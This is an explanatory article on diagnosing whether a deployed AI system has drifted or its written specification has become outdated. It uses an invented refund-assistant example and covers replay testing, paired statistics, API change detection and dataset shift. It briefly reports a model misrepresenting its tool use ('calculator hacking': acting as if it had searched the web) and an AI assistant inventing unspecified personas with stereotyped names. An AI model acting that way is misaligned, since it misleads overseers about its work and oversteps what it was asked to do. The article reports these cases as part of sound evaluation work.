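# Telling model drift from an outdated specification in deployed AI systems

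## How a system, its specification and the need behind it can come apart

Organisations that deploy an AI system usually write down how it should behave, but the system and the written rules may later disagree. Engineers tend to call this "model drift" and look for a fault in the model, which they often find. But the same disagreement can appear when the model works as well as ever and the rules are outdated because the business or the law has changed. It can also appear when the system gets different users, or when the people marking its answers start to mark differently. Someone has to diagnose the cause before choosing a remedy, because changing a system to fit an outdated rule makes it worse at its job. If the system is faulty, rewriting the rule to match it hides the fault. The tools for this diagnosis come mostly from older fields: requirements engineering (the study of what a system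 is for and how to write that down), software testing, and the statistics of changing data.

In an invented example, a shop uses a language model rented from a vendor to answer customers' questions about refunds. The assistant's specification allows refunds for 30 days. In January the shop samples 1,000 conversations, grades each one against the specification, and passes 940. In June it grades another 1,000 the same way and passes 860. With samples of that size, chance alone would rarely move the pass rate by more than two or three percentage points, so something changed. Between the two samples, the vendor updated the model, the shop changed the refund limit on its public help pages to 45 days, and more questions came in from abroad. Any of these three changes, or some mixture of them, could have produced the whole drop.

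### The reference model and its two obligations

Telling model drift from an outdated specification requires separate names for what people want, what the document prescribes and what the machine does. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) defines a requirement as a relationship that people want to see in the world around the machine, and a specification as a description of machine behaviour that is enough to bring it about. In the paper's example, a zoo wants nobody to get through its turnstile without paying, but the controlling computer cannot detect a visitor entering. It can detect a coin and a push on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the turnstile. The specification therefore has to be written in terms of coins, pushes and locks. Meeting it ensures that nobody enters without paying only because of facts about turnstiles, such as that nobody can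 enter without first pushing the barrier.

*A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (Gunter, Gunter, Jackson and Zave, 2000) reduces the scheme to five letters and explains them with a hospital patient monitor. The requirement, R, is that a nurse gets a warning if a patient's heart stops. The machine, M, is a computer with a sound sensor at the patient's chest and a buzzer at the nurses' station, and P is the program that runs on it. M cannot detect a stopped heart or a nurse, so the scheme also needs W, the assumptions about the world: when a heart stops, the sound from the chest stays below a certain threshold for a certain time, and some nurse is always close enough to hear the buzzer. The specification, S, then needs to mention only things the machine can sense or do: if the sound falls below the threshold, the buzzer goes off.

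Two obligations follow, and it helps to name them:

- Adequacy: W ∧ S ⇒ R. If the world is as assumed and the machine behaves as specified, people get what they need.
- Conformance: M ∧ P ⇒ S. The program, running on that machine, behaves as specified.

When both hold, W, M and P together yield R, which is what the hospital is paying for. (There is some small print. An implication is trivially true if its premises contradict each other, so W and S must also be capable of being true together.)

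The two obligations can fail separately. Suppose the hospital moves the nurses' station to the far end of a corridor, and the buzzer sounds exactly as specified but nobody hears it. The system still conforms to its specification, but the specification is no longer adequate. If a programmer instead types in the wrong threshold and the buzzer stays silent, the specification is fine and the program is at fault. The patient is equally badly off in both cases, so you can't tell from the outcome on the ward where the fault lies.

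Software can meet its specification and still fail to meet the requirement behind it. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) discusses an example, the Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt that crashed at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. In Easterbrook's simplified version, the requirement is that reverse thrust should work only when the aircraft is moving on the runway. Software cannot sense this directly, so the specification ties reverse thrust to pulses from the wheels, on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. The aircraft touched down very lightly on a wet runway, the flight computer did not detect the touchdown, and the pilot could not engage reverse thrust. The plane overran the runway and two people died. Easterbrook notes that there were several factors, but on this account the software met its specification, so testing it against that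 specification would not have caught the problem.

In the refund case, R is that customers get the refunds the shop has decided to grant, and no others. S is the 30-day rule. W includes things like "the order record holds the right date". M is the vendor's model and the order database, and P is the shop's own code, settings and prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation). Unlike the hospital, the shop does not control M. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how vendors change model weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure while the address that customers' software calls stays the same. The system can therefore stop conforming to S even if the shop changes nothing.

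Suppose the shop has decided on 45 days. An assistant that refuses a refund on day 38 conforms to the specification but fails the customer. An assistant that refuses on day 12 breaks a rule that is still correct for that case. An assistant that has picked up the new limit from the help pages will grant the refund on day 38, which violates S but satisfies R. A grader using the 30-day rule marks that conversation as a failure, so some of June's 140 failures may be right answers.

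### What counts as the specification of an AI system

For the patient monitor, S is one sentence. For an AI system it can be surprisingly hard to say which document S is.

The obvious candidate for the specification is a written policy, but the prompt is another. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) call prompts behavioural specifications in *AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, and point out that a new model is a new interpreter of the same text. But the prompt is also part of P, because the model runs on it. If someone copies the refund policy into the prompt and leaves out a clause, the assistant can follow its prompt exactly and still break the policy. Anyone who checks the assistant only against the prompt will miss the violation.

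Tests and data can also be seen as specifications. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports Daniel Berry's view that a learned system's requirements specification consists of the measures used to evaluate it, the values that count as acceptable, and the background that justifies those values. On that view, "at least 90% of sampled conversations pass" would belong to S, and the refund assistant met it in January and missed it in June. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) treats the data in supervised learning, where people supply the right answer for each example, as detailed requirements for the intended behaviour. Christian Kästner goes further and regards the trained model itself as a specification learned from data. This view reflects the fact that a learning algorithm can work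 flawlessly and still produce the wrong behaviour, but it is awkward for diagnosis because if the model is its own specification, there is nothing left to compare it with.

Vendors also publish system cards, documents that describe a model and the product around it. According to *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), a claim in a system card can work as a specification for outsiders only if they can write prompts whose answers provide evidence for or against it. They can do this for a claim that the model refuses a certain kind of request, but generally not for a statement about how the developer trained the model.

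All of these sources leave things out, and the omissions matter. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested prompts that contained only some of 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, with an automatic check for each requirement. The models often met requirements that the prompt did not mention, but they did so inconsistently, and this guessed behaviour was more likely to degrade when the model changed. Writing every requirement into one prompt did not solve the problem, because the models followed long, complicated instructions less well. For example, the shop may never have written down that the assistant should answer in the customer's language. The assistant did so anyway in January, but in June, after the update, it sometimes answers in English. Customers reasonably see this as a fault, although the assistant has not violated any written requirement.

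*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) applies Jackson and Zave's scheme to machine learning and treats a failure as evidence of one of three things: incomplete assumptions about the world, unrealistic or underspecified requirements, or an inadequate specification. But it draws the boundaries differently, putting the training data, the learned model and the control logic inside S. That suits its purpose of choosing what to repair, but it merges the two obligations, so "the specification is inadequate" can mean a stale rule or a bad model. Keeping M and P separate from S avoids this ambiguity.

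### Why a learned component conforms only at a rate

M ∧ P ⇒ S is a statement of logic and allows no exceptions. Language models do not meet that standard, partly because the same input can produce different outputs. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, treat this variation as normal for AI systems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites figures of 2.8% and 7.0% for how often a single version of an OpenAI model gave a different answer when researchers repeated a question.

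The best current models are highly accurate but still inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. A specification containing the word "always" was therefore probably false from the start.

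Failures also cluster in particular kinds of input. In Kelly and colleagues' results, 73% of the wrong answers concerned visual perception. Bennaceur and colleagues tested a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. It detected adults fairly steadily but consistently missed children, with confidence too low to trigger the brakes. In the scenarios that had failed, every run ended in a collision before they retrained the detector on 1,000 labelled images of child pedestrians. After retraining, none did in normal weather. On a test set with few children, the detector's average score could have looked good even before retraining.

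So conformance, for a learned component, is a rate over some stated mix of inputs. It is worth writing this out, because the formula does much of the diagnostic work. Let q(x) be the share of input x in the traffic, π(y | x) the chance that the system answers x with y, and g(x, y) equal 1 if the grader passes that answer and 0 if not. Then

expected pass rate = Σₓ Σᵧ q(x) · π(y | x) · g(x, y)

### Where a mismatch can come from

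That sum has three factors, so apart from sampling noise, the pass rate can change only through a change in the inputs (q), the system (π) or the scoring (g). For the refund assistant, a change in any one of them is enough to change the pass rate.

Three explanations fit the fall in the pass rate from 94% to 86% equally well. The updated model may get eight more of every 100 wrong on the same questions. Or the assistant may not have changed at all, and passes 95% of questions from the home country and 65% of questions from abroad. If the foreign share rises from about 3% to 30%, the total falls from 94% to 86%. Or a grader may have read the new help pages and begun to mark by the 45-day limit. If 80 of the 1,000 conversations concern purchases between 31 and 45 days old, and the assistant refuses them all as it did in January, those 80 passes become failures.

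The formula does not include the need, R. If the shop moves to 45 days and nobody tells the assistant or the graders, the pass rate can stay at 94% while the assistant refuses refunds to customers who are owed them. A steady pass rate is therefore no evidence that the specification is still right. A changed need affects the pass rate only when it changes one of the three factors, for example because a grader happens to read the help pages.

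That leaves five places to look when a system and its specification disagree, or when they agree and people are unhappy anyway:

- The system changed. It does something different with the same inputs, because of new weights, prompts, tools, settings or code.
- The inputs or the world changed. Different questions arrive, or an assumption in W has stopped holding. (Statisticians call a change in the data dataset shift and divide it by whether the mix of inputs or the right answers moved.)
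- The need changed, and S still serves the old one.
- The scoring changed, either in the written criterion or in how a grader applies it.
- The specification was wrong from the start.

Unlike the others, the last item leaves no date to search for. Suppose the shop's rule counts the 30 days from the order date rather than the delivery date. Domestic parcels arrive in two days, so nobody minds, but a parcel sent abroad takes three weeks, which leaves the customer nine days to decide. Foreign orders then lead to complaints about a flaw that was already there. Comparing the January and June versions of the rule will turn up nothing, because the rule hasn't changed. One could argue about whether this rule was always wrong or has become outdated, and the answer depends on whether its writers could reasonably rely on short delivery times when they wrote it. The Warsaw assumption looks like a clearer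 case of a rule that was always wrong, since wheels could fail to turn on a wet runway long before 1993.

The boundary between a changed need and a changed world is also imprecise, because it depends on how R is worded. If R reads "refunds within 30 days", the move to 45 days changes the need, but if R reads "refunds according to the shop's terms", the move changes a fact in W. Adequacy fails in both cases, and the fix is a new S. The help pages can't show whether the shop decided on 45 days or someone on the web team made a mistake. Only a person with authority over refunds can answer that.

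Several causes can also act at once. They can offset each other, so an update that fixes 30 conversations in the sample and breaks 110 produces the same net loss of 80 as one that breaks 80 and fixes none. They can also depend on each other. If the assistant looks up the help pages before it answers, the old model may have followed its 30-day instruction regardless of what they said, while the new model follows the pages and quotes 45 days. In that case, neither the update nor the change to the pages would have had any effect without the other, so there is no single way to divide the drop between them. The labels also depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. The text of the help pages is an input if it lies outside the boundary and part of the system if it lies inside, so an investigator has to choose one boundary and keep to it.

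### The two meanings of "model drift"

The common term "model drift" does not help much here, because in one established use it means that the world has changed while the model has stayed the same. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on AI in medical devices lists changes in clinical practice, patients and data inputs, and says that people commonly call such changes data drift, concept drift or model drift, as if the three were interchangeable. TechTarget's *Managing drift in AI models and data*, a trade-press guide, says that drift does no lasting damage to the model, whose performance would recover if the old kind of data returned, though it later distinguishes data drift from model drift. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) formally defines strong model drift as the case where no single model from a given class does well in both of two time windows.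 This is a property of the data and could hold even if nobody had deployed a model.

People who use a vendor's model tend to mean something else by "model drift". Badagi and colleagues define it as a change in the model's own behaviour when the team using it has changed nothing, typically because the vendor has quietly updated it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes "version drift", where the model behind a name stays the same but the provider changes how it delivers it, from "product drift", where the provider replaces or removes the model. In both cases the user keeps calling the same name, and nothing in the response reveals the change.

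TechTarget's remark about the old data returning suggests a test, which is to give the refund assistant January's questions again in June. If only the customers have changed, it should do about as well as it did in January, allowing for its usual inconsistency, but if the vendor has made the model worse on those questions, it will do worse. The first problem calls for retraining or extending the system for the new customers, and the second for going back to the earlier version or adjusting the prompt. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) puts silent vendor updates and shifts in the inputs in a single "Model Drift" class, even though the stated aim of its taxonomy is for each class to point to its own remedy. "System change" and "dataset shift" are safer terms. An outdated specification is neither of these, and a team that logs every mismatch as drift has no category for it.

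## Testing whether the system itself has changed

Giving January's questions to the June assistant is an example of a replay, which means running stored inputs through an old and a new version of a system and comparing the outputs. In the pass-rate formula, a replay keeps the inputs (q) and the scoring (g) fixed, so any difference beyond chance must come from the system (π). Most of the work in a replay is making sure that nothing but the system changed.

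### Checking what is deployed

Before replaying anything, the shop should check that the assistant it is running in June is the one it meant to run. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, Brennan and Cheong (2026) describe a research assistant they built to search an archive of about 6,900 documents through six personas, each with a written specification of what to look for and what to ignore. When they moved the system to a new development environment, three personas disappeared and were replaced by three that nobody had specified, which an AI assistant in that environment had apparently made up. Several paired an ethnically coded name with a stereotyped role, such as an East Asian name for a technology critic.

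All of this happened before any user had typed a query. Brennan and Cheong argue that a substitution like this should also show up in measurements of behaviour. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Comparing the deployed text with the intended text takes less work than measuring behaviour, and it locates the fault directly.

Checking whether the refund assistant has changed means comparing the model's identifier, the prompt, the settings, the shop's own code and the tools. It is easy to miss recording the exact identifier. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used a model called "jev-latest", and its main runs did not log which version answered. A separate check on the same day did log the version and found that a single one had answered all 2,250 requests, so the missing logs probably did no harm. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded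 LLM Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the identifier and logging it with every decision, but warns that a cloud model may still change without notice.

Memory also needs checking. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent that keeps information between sessions is a different system to test from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change. If the refund assistant keeps notes on customers, the shop has to restore January's notes as well.

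### Freezing the inputs, documents and tools

The shop now takes its 1,000 stored January conversations, cuts each one off after a customer's message, and has the new version write the next reply. It cuts them there because the customer's later messages were responses to the old assistant and might make no sense after a different answer.

The new version also needs the same order record, help pages and date that the old one had. The date is easy to forget. If the assistant calculates a purchase's age from the computer's clock, replaying January conversations in June will make the purchases appear five months older, and the assistant will correctly refuse nearly every refund.

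*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes two ways to replay a past run. In a mock replay, the new model receives the tool results recorded in the original run. In a live replay, the system queries its tools again and uses their current results. A live replay of the refund conversations would fetch June's help pages, so a changed answer could come from the new model or from the 45-day limit on the page. A mock replay separates these two causes by giving the new model the same help pages as the original run.

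Mock replay has no recorded result to return when the new version does something the old one never did, such as looking up a second order. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) addresses this with a tool that records every model call, tool call and routing decision, then lets a developer run some of those steps live while the rest come from the record. If a recorded step occurs more or fewer times than in the original, the replay stops with an error. The paper tests six incidents, including one in which an agent issued a refund equal to the order number. When every step came from the record, both the faulty and the repaired code failed the test, because the repaired code never ran. When the agent's tool ran live, the faulty version failed and the repaired one passed in all six cases. The tests used a simulated model that always gave the same reply, so they show that the mechanism works but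 give little evidence of how well it works with a real model.

The shop should then replace the model but keep January's help pages, replace the pages but keep the old model, and finally replace both. With the original run, that makes four combinations. Replacing both is worth testing because, as mentioned earlier, the new model may follow the help pages where the old one ignored them. In that case, neither single swap would have any effect. Each additional component doubles the number of combinations, so in practice people test the single swaps and a few pairs they suspect.

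In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues regenerated the last reply in real ChatGPT conversations with a newer model to forecast how often that model would misbehave after release. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, and most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The real rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 conversations, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7.

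To find out why, the researchers changed one factor at a time. They first replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, so that only the replay environment differed from real use. Then, in the same replay environment, they compared GPT-5.4's replies on its own conversations with its replies on GPT-5.2's conversations. Differences between the replay and production environments accounted for most of the largest errors. If the two environments had matched perfectly, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference in the software used to generate the replies, which they have since fixed. Errors from an imperfect copy of the production system can therefore look like a large change in the model.

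### Measuring ordinary variation

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so some conversations will change from pass to fail even if the system has not changed. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, notes that outputs vary even under settings meant to prevent this, so it ran each configuration three times.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the noise in a test score into two parts. One comes from the choice of questions, and the other from variation in the model's answers to the same question. Testing both versions on the same questions removes much of the first part but leaves the second. Running the old version twice on those questions and comparing the scores measures what remains.

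Chen, Zaharia and Zou did this with a set of survey questions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). The repeat figures mentioned earlier, 2.8% for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 7.0% for the June version, come from their study. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers changed, far more than repetition alone would produce.

Without such a baseline, a single changed result is hard to interpret. *Test Before You Deploy* reports trials in which a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, but the model's output failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the vendor's infrastructure changed without notice. That may be right, but with only one output per day, ordinary variation could explain the failure just as well.

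### The refund replay

Suppose the shop has done all this and replays the January conversations with the new model and January's help pages. One grader marks both sets of replies by the 30-day rule, in mixed order and without knowing which version wrote which, since graders can change too. The old model passes 940 conversations and the new one passes 930:

| | New model passes | New model fails | Total |
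|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old model passes | 915 | 25 | 940 |
| Old model fails | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The question is whether the 25 conversations that got worse outnumber the 15 that got better by more than chance would allow. The other 960 had the same result both times, so they don't help to decide which version is better. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the two counts that changed. With b = 25 and c = 15, the statistic is

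(b − c)² / (b + c) = (25 − 15)² / 40 = 2.5

If neither version were better, this number would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 2.5 about 11% of the time, so the result is compatible with no net change. A more cautious formula, which *LLMAdBench* (2026) uses to compare systems, subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring and gives 2.0. One can also treat the 40 changed conversations as fair coin tosses and calculate the probability directly, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) does when comparing a Yiddish language model with Llama. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 then has a probability of about 15%.

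A test of this kind only asks whether there is any change at all, and the shop mainly wants to know how large it could be. The estimated change is −10 in 1,000, or −1.0 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(40 − 100/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0063

which gives a 95% interval of about −2.2 to +0.2 points. If the shop had ignored the pairing and treated the two sets as separate samples, the interval would have run from about −3.2 to +1.2. (Both intervals assume that the conversations are independent. If many of them come from the same few customers, the shop should use clustered standard errors, which allow for this, as *MARO* does.)

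The pass rate fell by eight points between January and June. The model update accounts for about one of those points, and probably no more than two or so, when measured on January's questions with January's help pages. The shop therefore has to look for other causes to explain most of the drop.

The 40 changed conversations are 4% of the total, which is within the range Chen and colleagues found when they ran a single version twice. They tested survey answers rather than refund decisions, so the shop should do its own repeat run. If running the old model twice also changes about 40 verdicts, the update may have changed nothing that matters here.

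An update that improves a model overall usually also makes it fail at some tasks it used to handle. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer open models on 164 programming problems. Every newer model scored higher, by 1.2 to 18.3 percentage points, but each also failed 10 to 17 problems that its predecessor had solved.

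Going back to the old version also introduces errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) used models to judge search results. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 produced a regression rate of 6.7% with one of the prompts. Moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements. Similarly, the refund shop would lose 15 correctly handled conversations to recover 25.

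### ChatGPT in 2023: changed behaviour or lost ability?

The shop should also read the 25 conversations that got worse, because a failed test doesn't always mean that the model has become less able. The dispute over Chen and colleagues' study is the classic example. The models in that study are long out of date, but failed tests are still hard to interpret for the same reason.

Chen and colleagues gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to say whether a number is prime, using 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer also shrank from 638 characters to about four. GPT-4's June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step and almost always answered "composite", which scores about 50% when half the numbers are composite, even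 if the model cannot identify primes.

The first version of the paper had tested the models only on prime numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University objected that a model that always answers "prime" would get full marks on such a test. When they tried 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's March version called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. They concluded that all four model versions were mostly guessing and that the data gave no evidence of a lost ability.

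The later figure of 84% on a balanced set doesn't necessarily contradict this. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites, including even numbers. They report that GPT-4 in March correctly recognised numbers divisible by 2 or 5, so much of the 84% could have come from easy cases. The June version did worse on that mixture of numbers, but it is much less clear that GPT-4 could ever test a hard number for primality.

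The programming task raised a similar problem. Chen and colleagues sent answers to 50 easy problems straight to an automatic judge. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the judge could not run code with those marks. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that an attempt to be more helpful had counted against the model. The revised paper also reports scores for the same answers with the extra text removed, and on that measure GPT-4 improved from 52% to 70%.

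I think the 10% figure is still correct as a measure of conformance, because the prompt asked for the code only and the June version did not comply. Any product that ran the output directly would have broken, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of ability.

A small software fix can strip the formatting marks, though, while a model that can no longer program has to be replaced. James Zou, one of the study's authors, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

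Format changes of this kind have continued. *Test Before You Deploy* reports that some Claude versions added explanations to answers that were supposed to contain only code, and that one wrapped its output in an extra layer of data. If the refund shop finds that many of its 25 failures are correct decisions in an unexpected format, it has a formatting problem to fix in those cases.

### Detecting an unannounced change from outside

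The shop knew that its vendor had updated the model. Often customers aren't told, and they can see only the text the model returns. The usual approach is then to collect answers to the same prompts on two dates and use a two-sample test to check whether both sets could have come from the same source.

The best statistical test in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two sets of answers. It measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they contain the same token (a word or a piece of one). It then adds the average similarity within the first set to the average within the second, and subtracts twice the average similarity across the two sets. If the system has not changed, the result should be close to zero. One can estimate how far from zero the result could fall by chance by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and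 recalculating.

With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected an altered model about three times in four. The alterations included compressing the model to save money and adding a hidden watermark to its text. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

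The 2024 test is cheap for one audit but expensive for hourly monitoring. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) puts the yearly cost of running it every hour at $146, against $0.14 for the paper's own method. That method sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each of several tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly between requests, so the method compares averages. It could detect a single step of further training.

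Researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with publicly available weights. They had no way to confirm these changes. Two providers declined to give details and two others did not reply. The method also needs log probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

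*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the model's text output. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can shift the output towards one of them. To find these prompts, the researchers send many short random ones three times each, at the setting with the least randomness, and keep those that produce more than one answer. On models they had deliberately altered, the method scored 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it cost $2.20 a year. The closest text-only rival scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. In 23 days of monitoring 53 services, the researchers found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters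 to a different one with 14 billion.

A customer may instead want to know whether a service is running the advertised model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the service with a genuine copy of the model, which the customer can run if the weights are public. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider can make this comparison harder by recognising test questions or by using a cheaper model for only some requests.

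Honest providers also make testing harder, because they choose different settings and add their own default prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026) first adjusts for shifts that affect all the answers together, then counts individual answers that still look very unlikely for the advertised model. Across 26 honest services, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, its detection rate for a provider that replaced 10% of answers was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, and zero in one of the other three. In the main comparison, adapted versions of the tests by Gao and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues never detected the 10% substitution when calibrated to tolerate the same variation among honest providers.

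The refund shop can use these methods as alarms and compare the date of an alarm with the date complaints began. An alarm does not show that refunds have got worse, since one step of further training might not alter any refund decision. Log-probability tracking also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software at the vendor. It can miss changes too, because a change that only makes answers shorter may leave the first token as it was. The shop still needs a replay to find out how a change affected its own conversations.

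### Where replay fails

Replay requires the old version, and vendors retire old versions. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept its dated snapshots for only a few months. Once the January model is gone, the shop can still compare new answers with the January answers it saved. But to measure how much the old model's answers vary, or to find out how it would handle June's questions, the shop has to run the model while it is still available.

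Live tools also make testing difficult. An untested assistant should not issue real refunds during a test, and there may be no recorded result for an action the new version attempts. Williams and colleagues replayed coding work by OpenAI employees with another model imitating the tools, then asked a model to pick the real run from a pair. It mistook the imitation for the real run 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had no extra help. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only versions of network services. This result is encouraging, but few organizations keep such complete records.

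Outsiders usually lack the conversation logs too. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. A regulator or researcher could use public chats to estimate roughly how a general chatbot has changed, but those chats would be a poor substitute for a shop's own refund conversations.

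The most serious limit of the replay in the refund example is that January's questions may no longer represent what customers ask. About 30 of the 1,000 January conversations came from abroad, compared with about 300 in June. Suppose that eight of the 25 conversations that got worse were among those 30, and that none of the 30 got better. Eight failures hardly affect the January result, but at the same rate the June sample would contain 80 extra failures, which is the whole drop. The replay result of −1.0 points would be correct for January's mix of customers but would greatly understate the decline for June's.

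So the shop should check where the 25 failures fall before it rules out the model as the cause. Thirty foreign conversations are too few to settle the question, even if only one or two of them got worse. A better test is to also give June's foreign questions to the January model. If the old model fails them about as often as the new one does, the update did not cause the failures.

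## Testing whether the inputs or the world have changed

If the update did not cause the failures on June's foreign questions, either those questions are harder or the right answers to them have changed. Statisticians have studied both possibilities for decades, mostly in models that predict a single label, such as whether a borrower will default. Much of that work also applies to a refund assistant because its answers, though written in prose, usually amount to a decision to refund or refuse.

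### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let X be the input and Y the right answer, which this literature calls the label. For the refund assistant, X is the customer's message plus the order record, and Y is "refund" or "refuse". The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of each pair of input and right answer. It can be factored in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

Here P(Y | X) is the chance of each right answer for a given input, and P(X | Y) is the chance of each input for a given right answer. The three standard kinds of dataset shift each change one factor:

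- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. More questions come from abroad, but the right decision on each question is the same as before.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not. In winter more patients have flu, but a patient with flu has the same symptoms as in summer.
- Concept shift: P(Y | X) changes. The shop moves to 45 days, and the right answer to a request on day 38 changes from "refuse" to "refund".

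The flu example comes from *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which also cites a finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools have a plan for monitoring after release.

The more natural factoring depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of a mole wouldn't change the biopsy result, because the disease causes the mole's appearance. But if someone edited a scan, a doctor would draw a different outline around the tumour. Refund decisions are like the tumour outlines because they follow from the order record.

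Researchers use the term "concept drift" in conflicting ways. Dolin and colleagues reserve it for a change in P(Y | X) while P(X) stays fixed. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) apply it to any change in the joint distribution, which includes covariate shift. In *Time to Retrain?*, Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) found that other researchers call a change in the inputs alone "virtual concept drift" and sometimes drop the word "virtual". Pham and colleagues warn that many methods presented as concept drift detectors monitor only the inputs.

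The term "label shift" is sometimes used inconsistently too. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) illustrates it with inflation, using the example that the same groceries cost more in 2022 than in 2001. By the definitions above, that is concept shift, because the right answer for the same input has changed.

### Comparing inputs without labels

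Covariate shift is the easiest kind to detect, because the shop only has to compare January's inputs with June's. For a single number, such as the age of a purchase, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two months' cumulative curves. For text, the shop can turn each message into a list of numbers and calculate the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares similarity within each month to similarity across the two. Gao and colleagues did this with model outputs. The shop can also train a classifier to tell June's messages from January's. If the classifier does better than chance on messages it has not seen, the inputs have changed.

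These comparisons become slow with very large datasets. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025), a paper from American Express, saves time by splitting the data into batches. The method measures the distance from each batch of training data to a batch of older data and to a batch of new data, then uses a paired t-test to check whether the two distances differ on average.

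A change in the inputs can be obvious and still matter little. Suppose, in a milder version of the refund example, that the foreign share rises from 20% to 40% instead of from 3% to 30%. With 1,000 conversations in each sample, that difference is more than nine standard errors, so any reasonable test will detect it. Banks often use the population stability index instead:

PSI = Σ (q − p) · ln(q / p)

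where p and q are the old and new shares of each group. For this change the index is 0.196. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, reports that firms commonly treat values above 0.2 as significant, although the cut-off has no theoretical basis. So the test would raise an alarm and the index would not, and neither result says anything about the pass rate.

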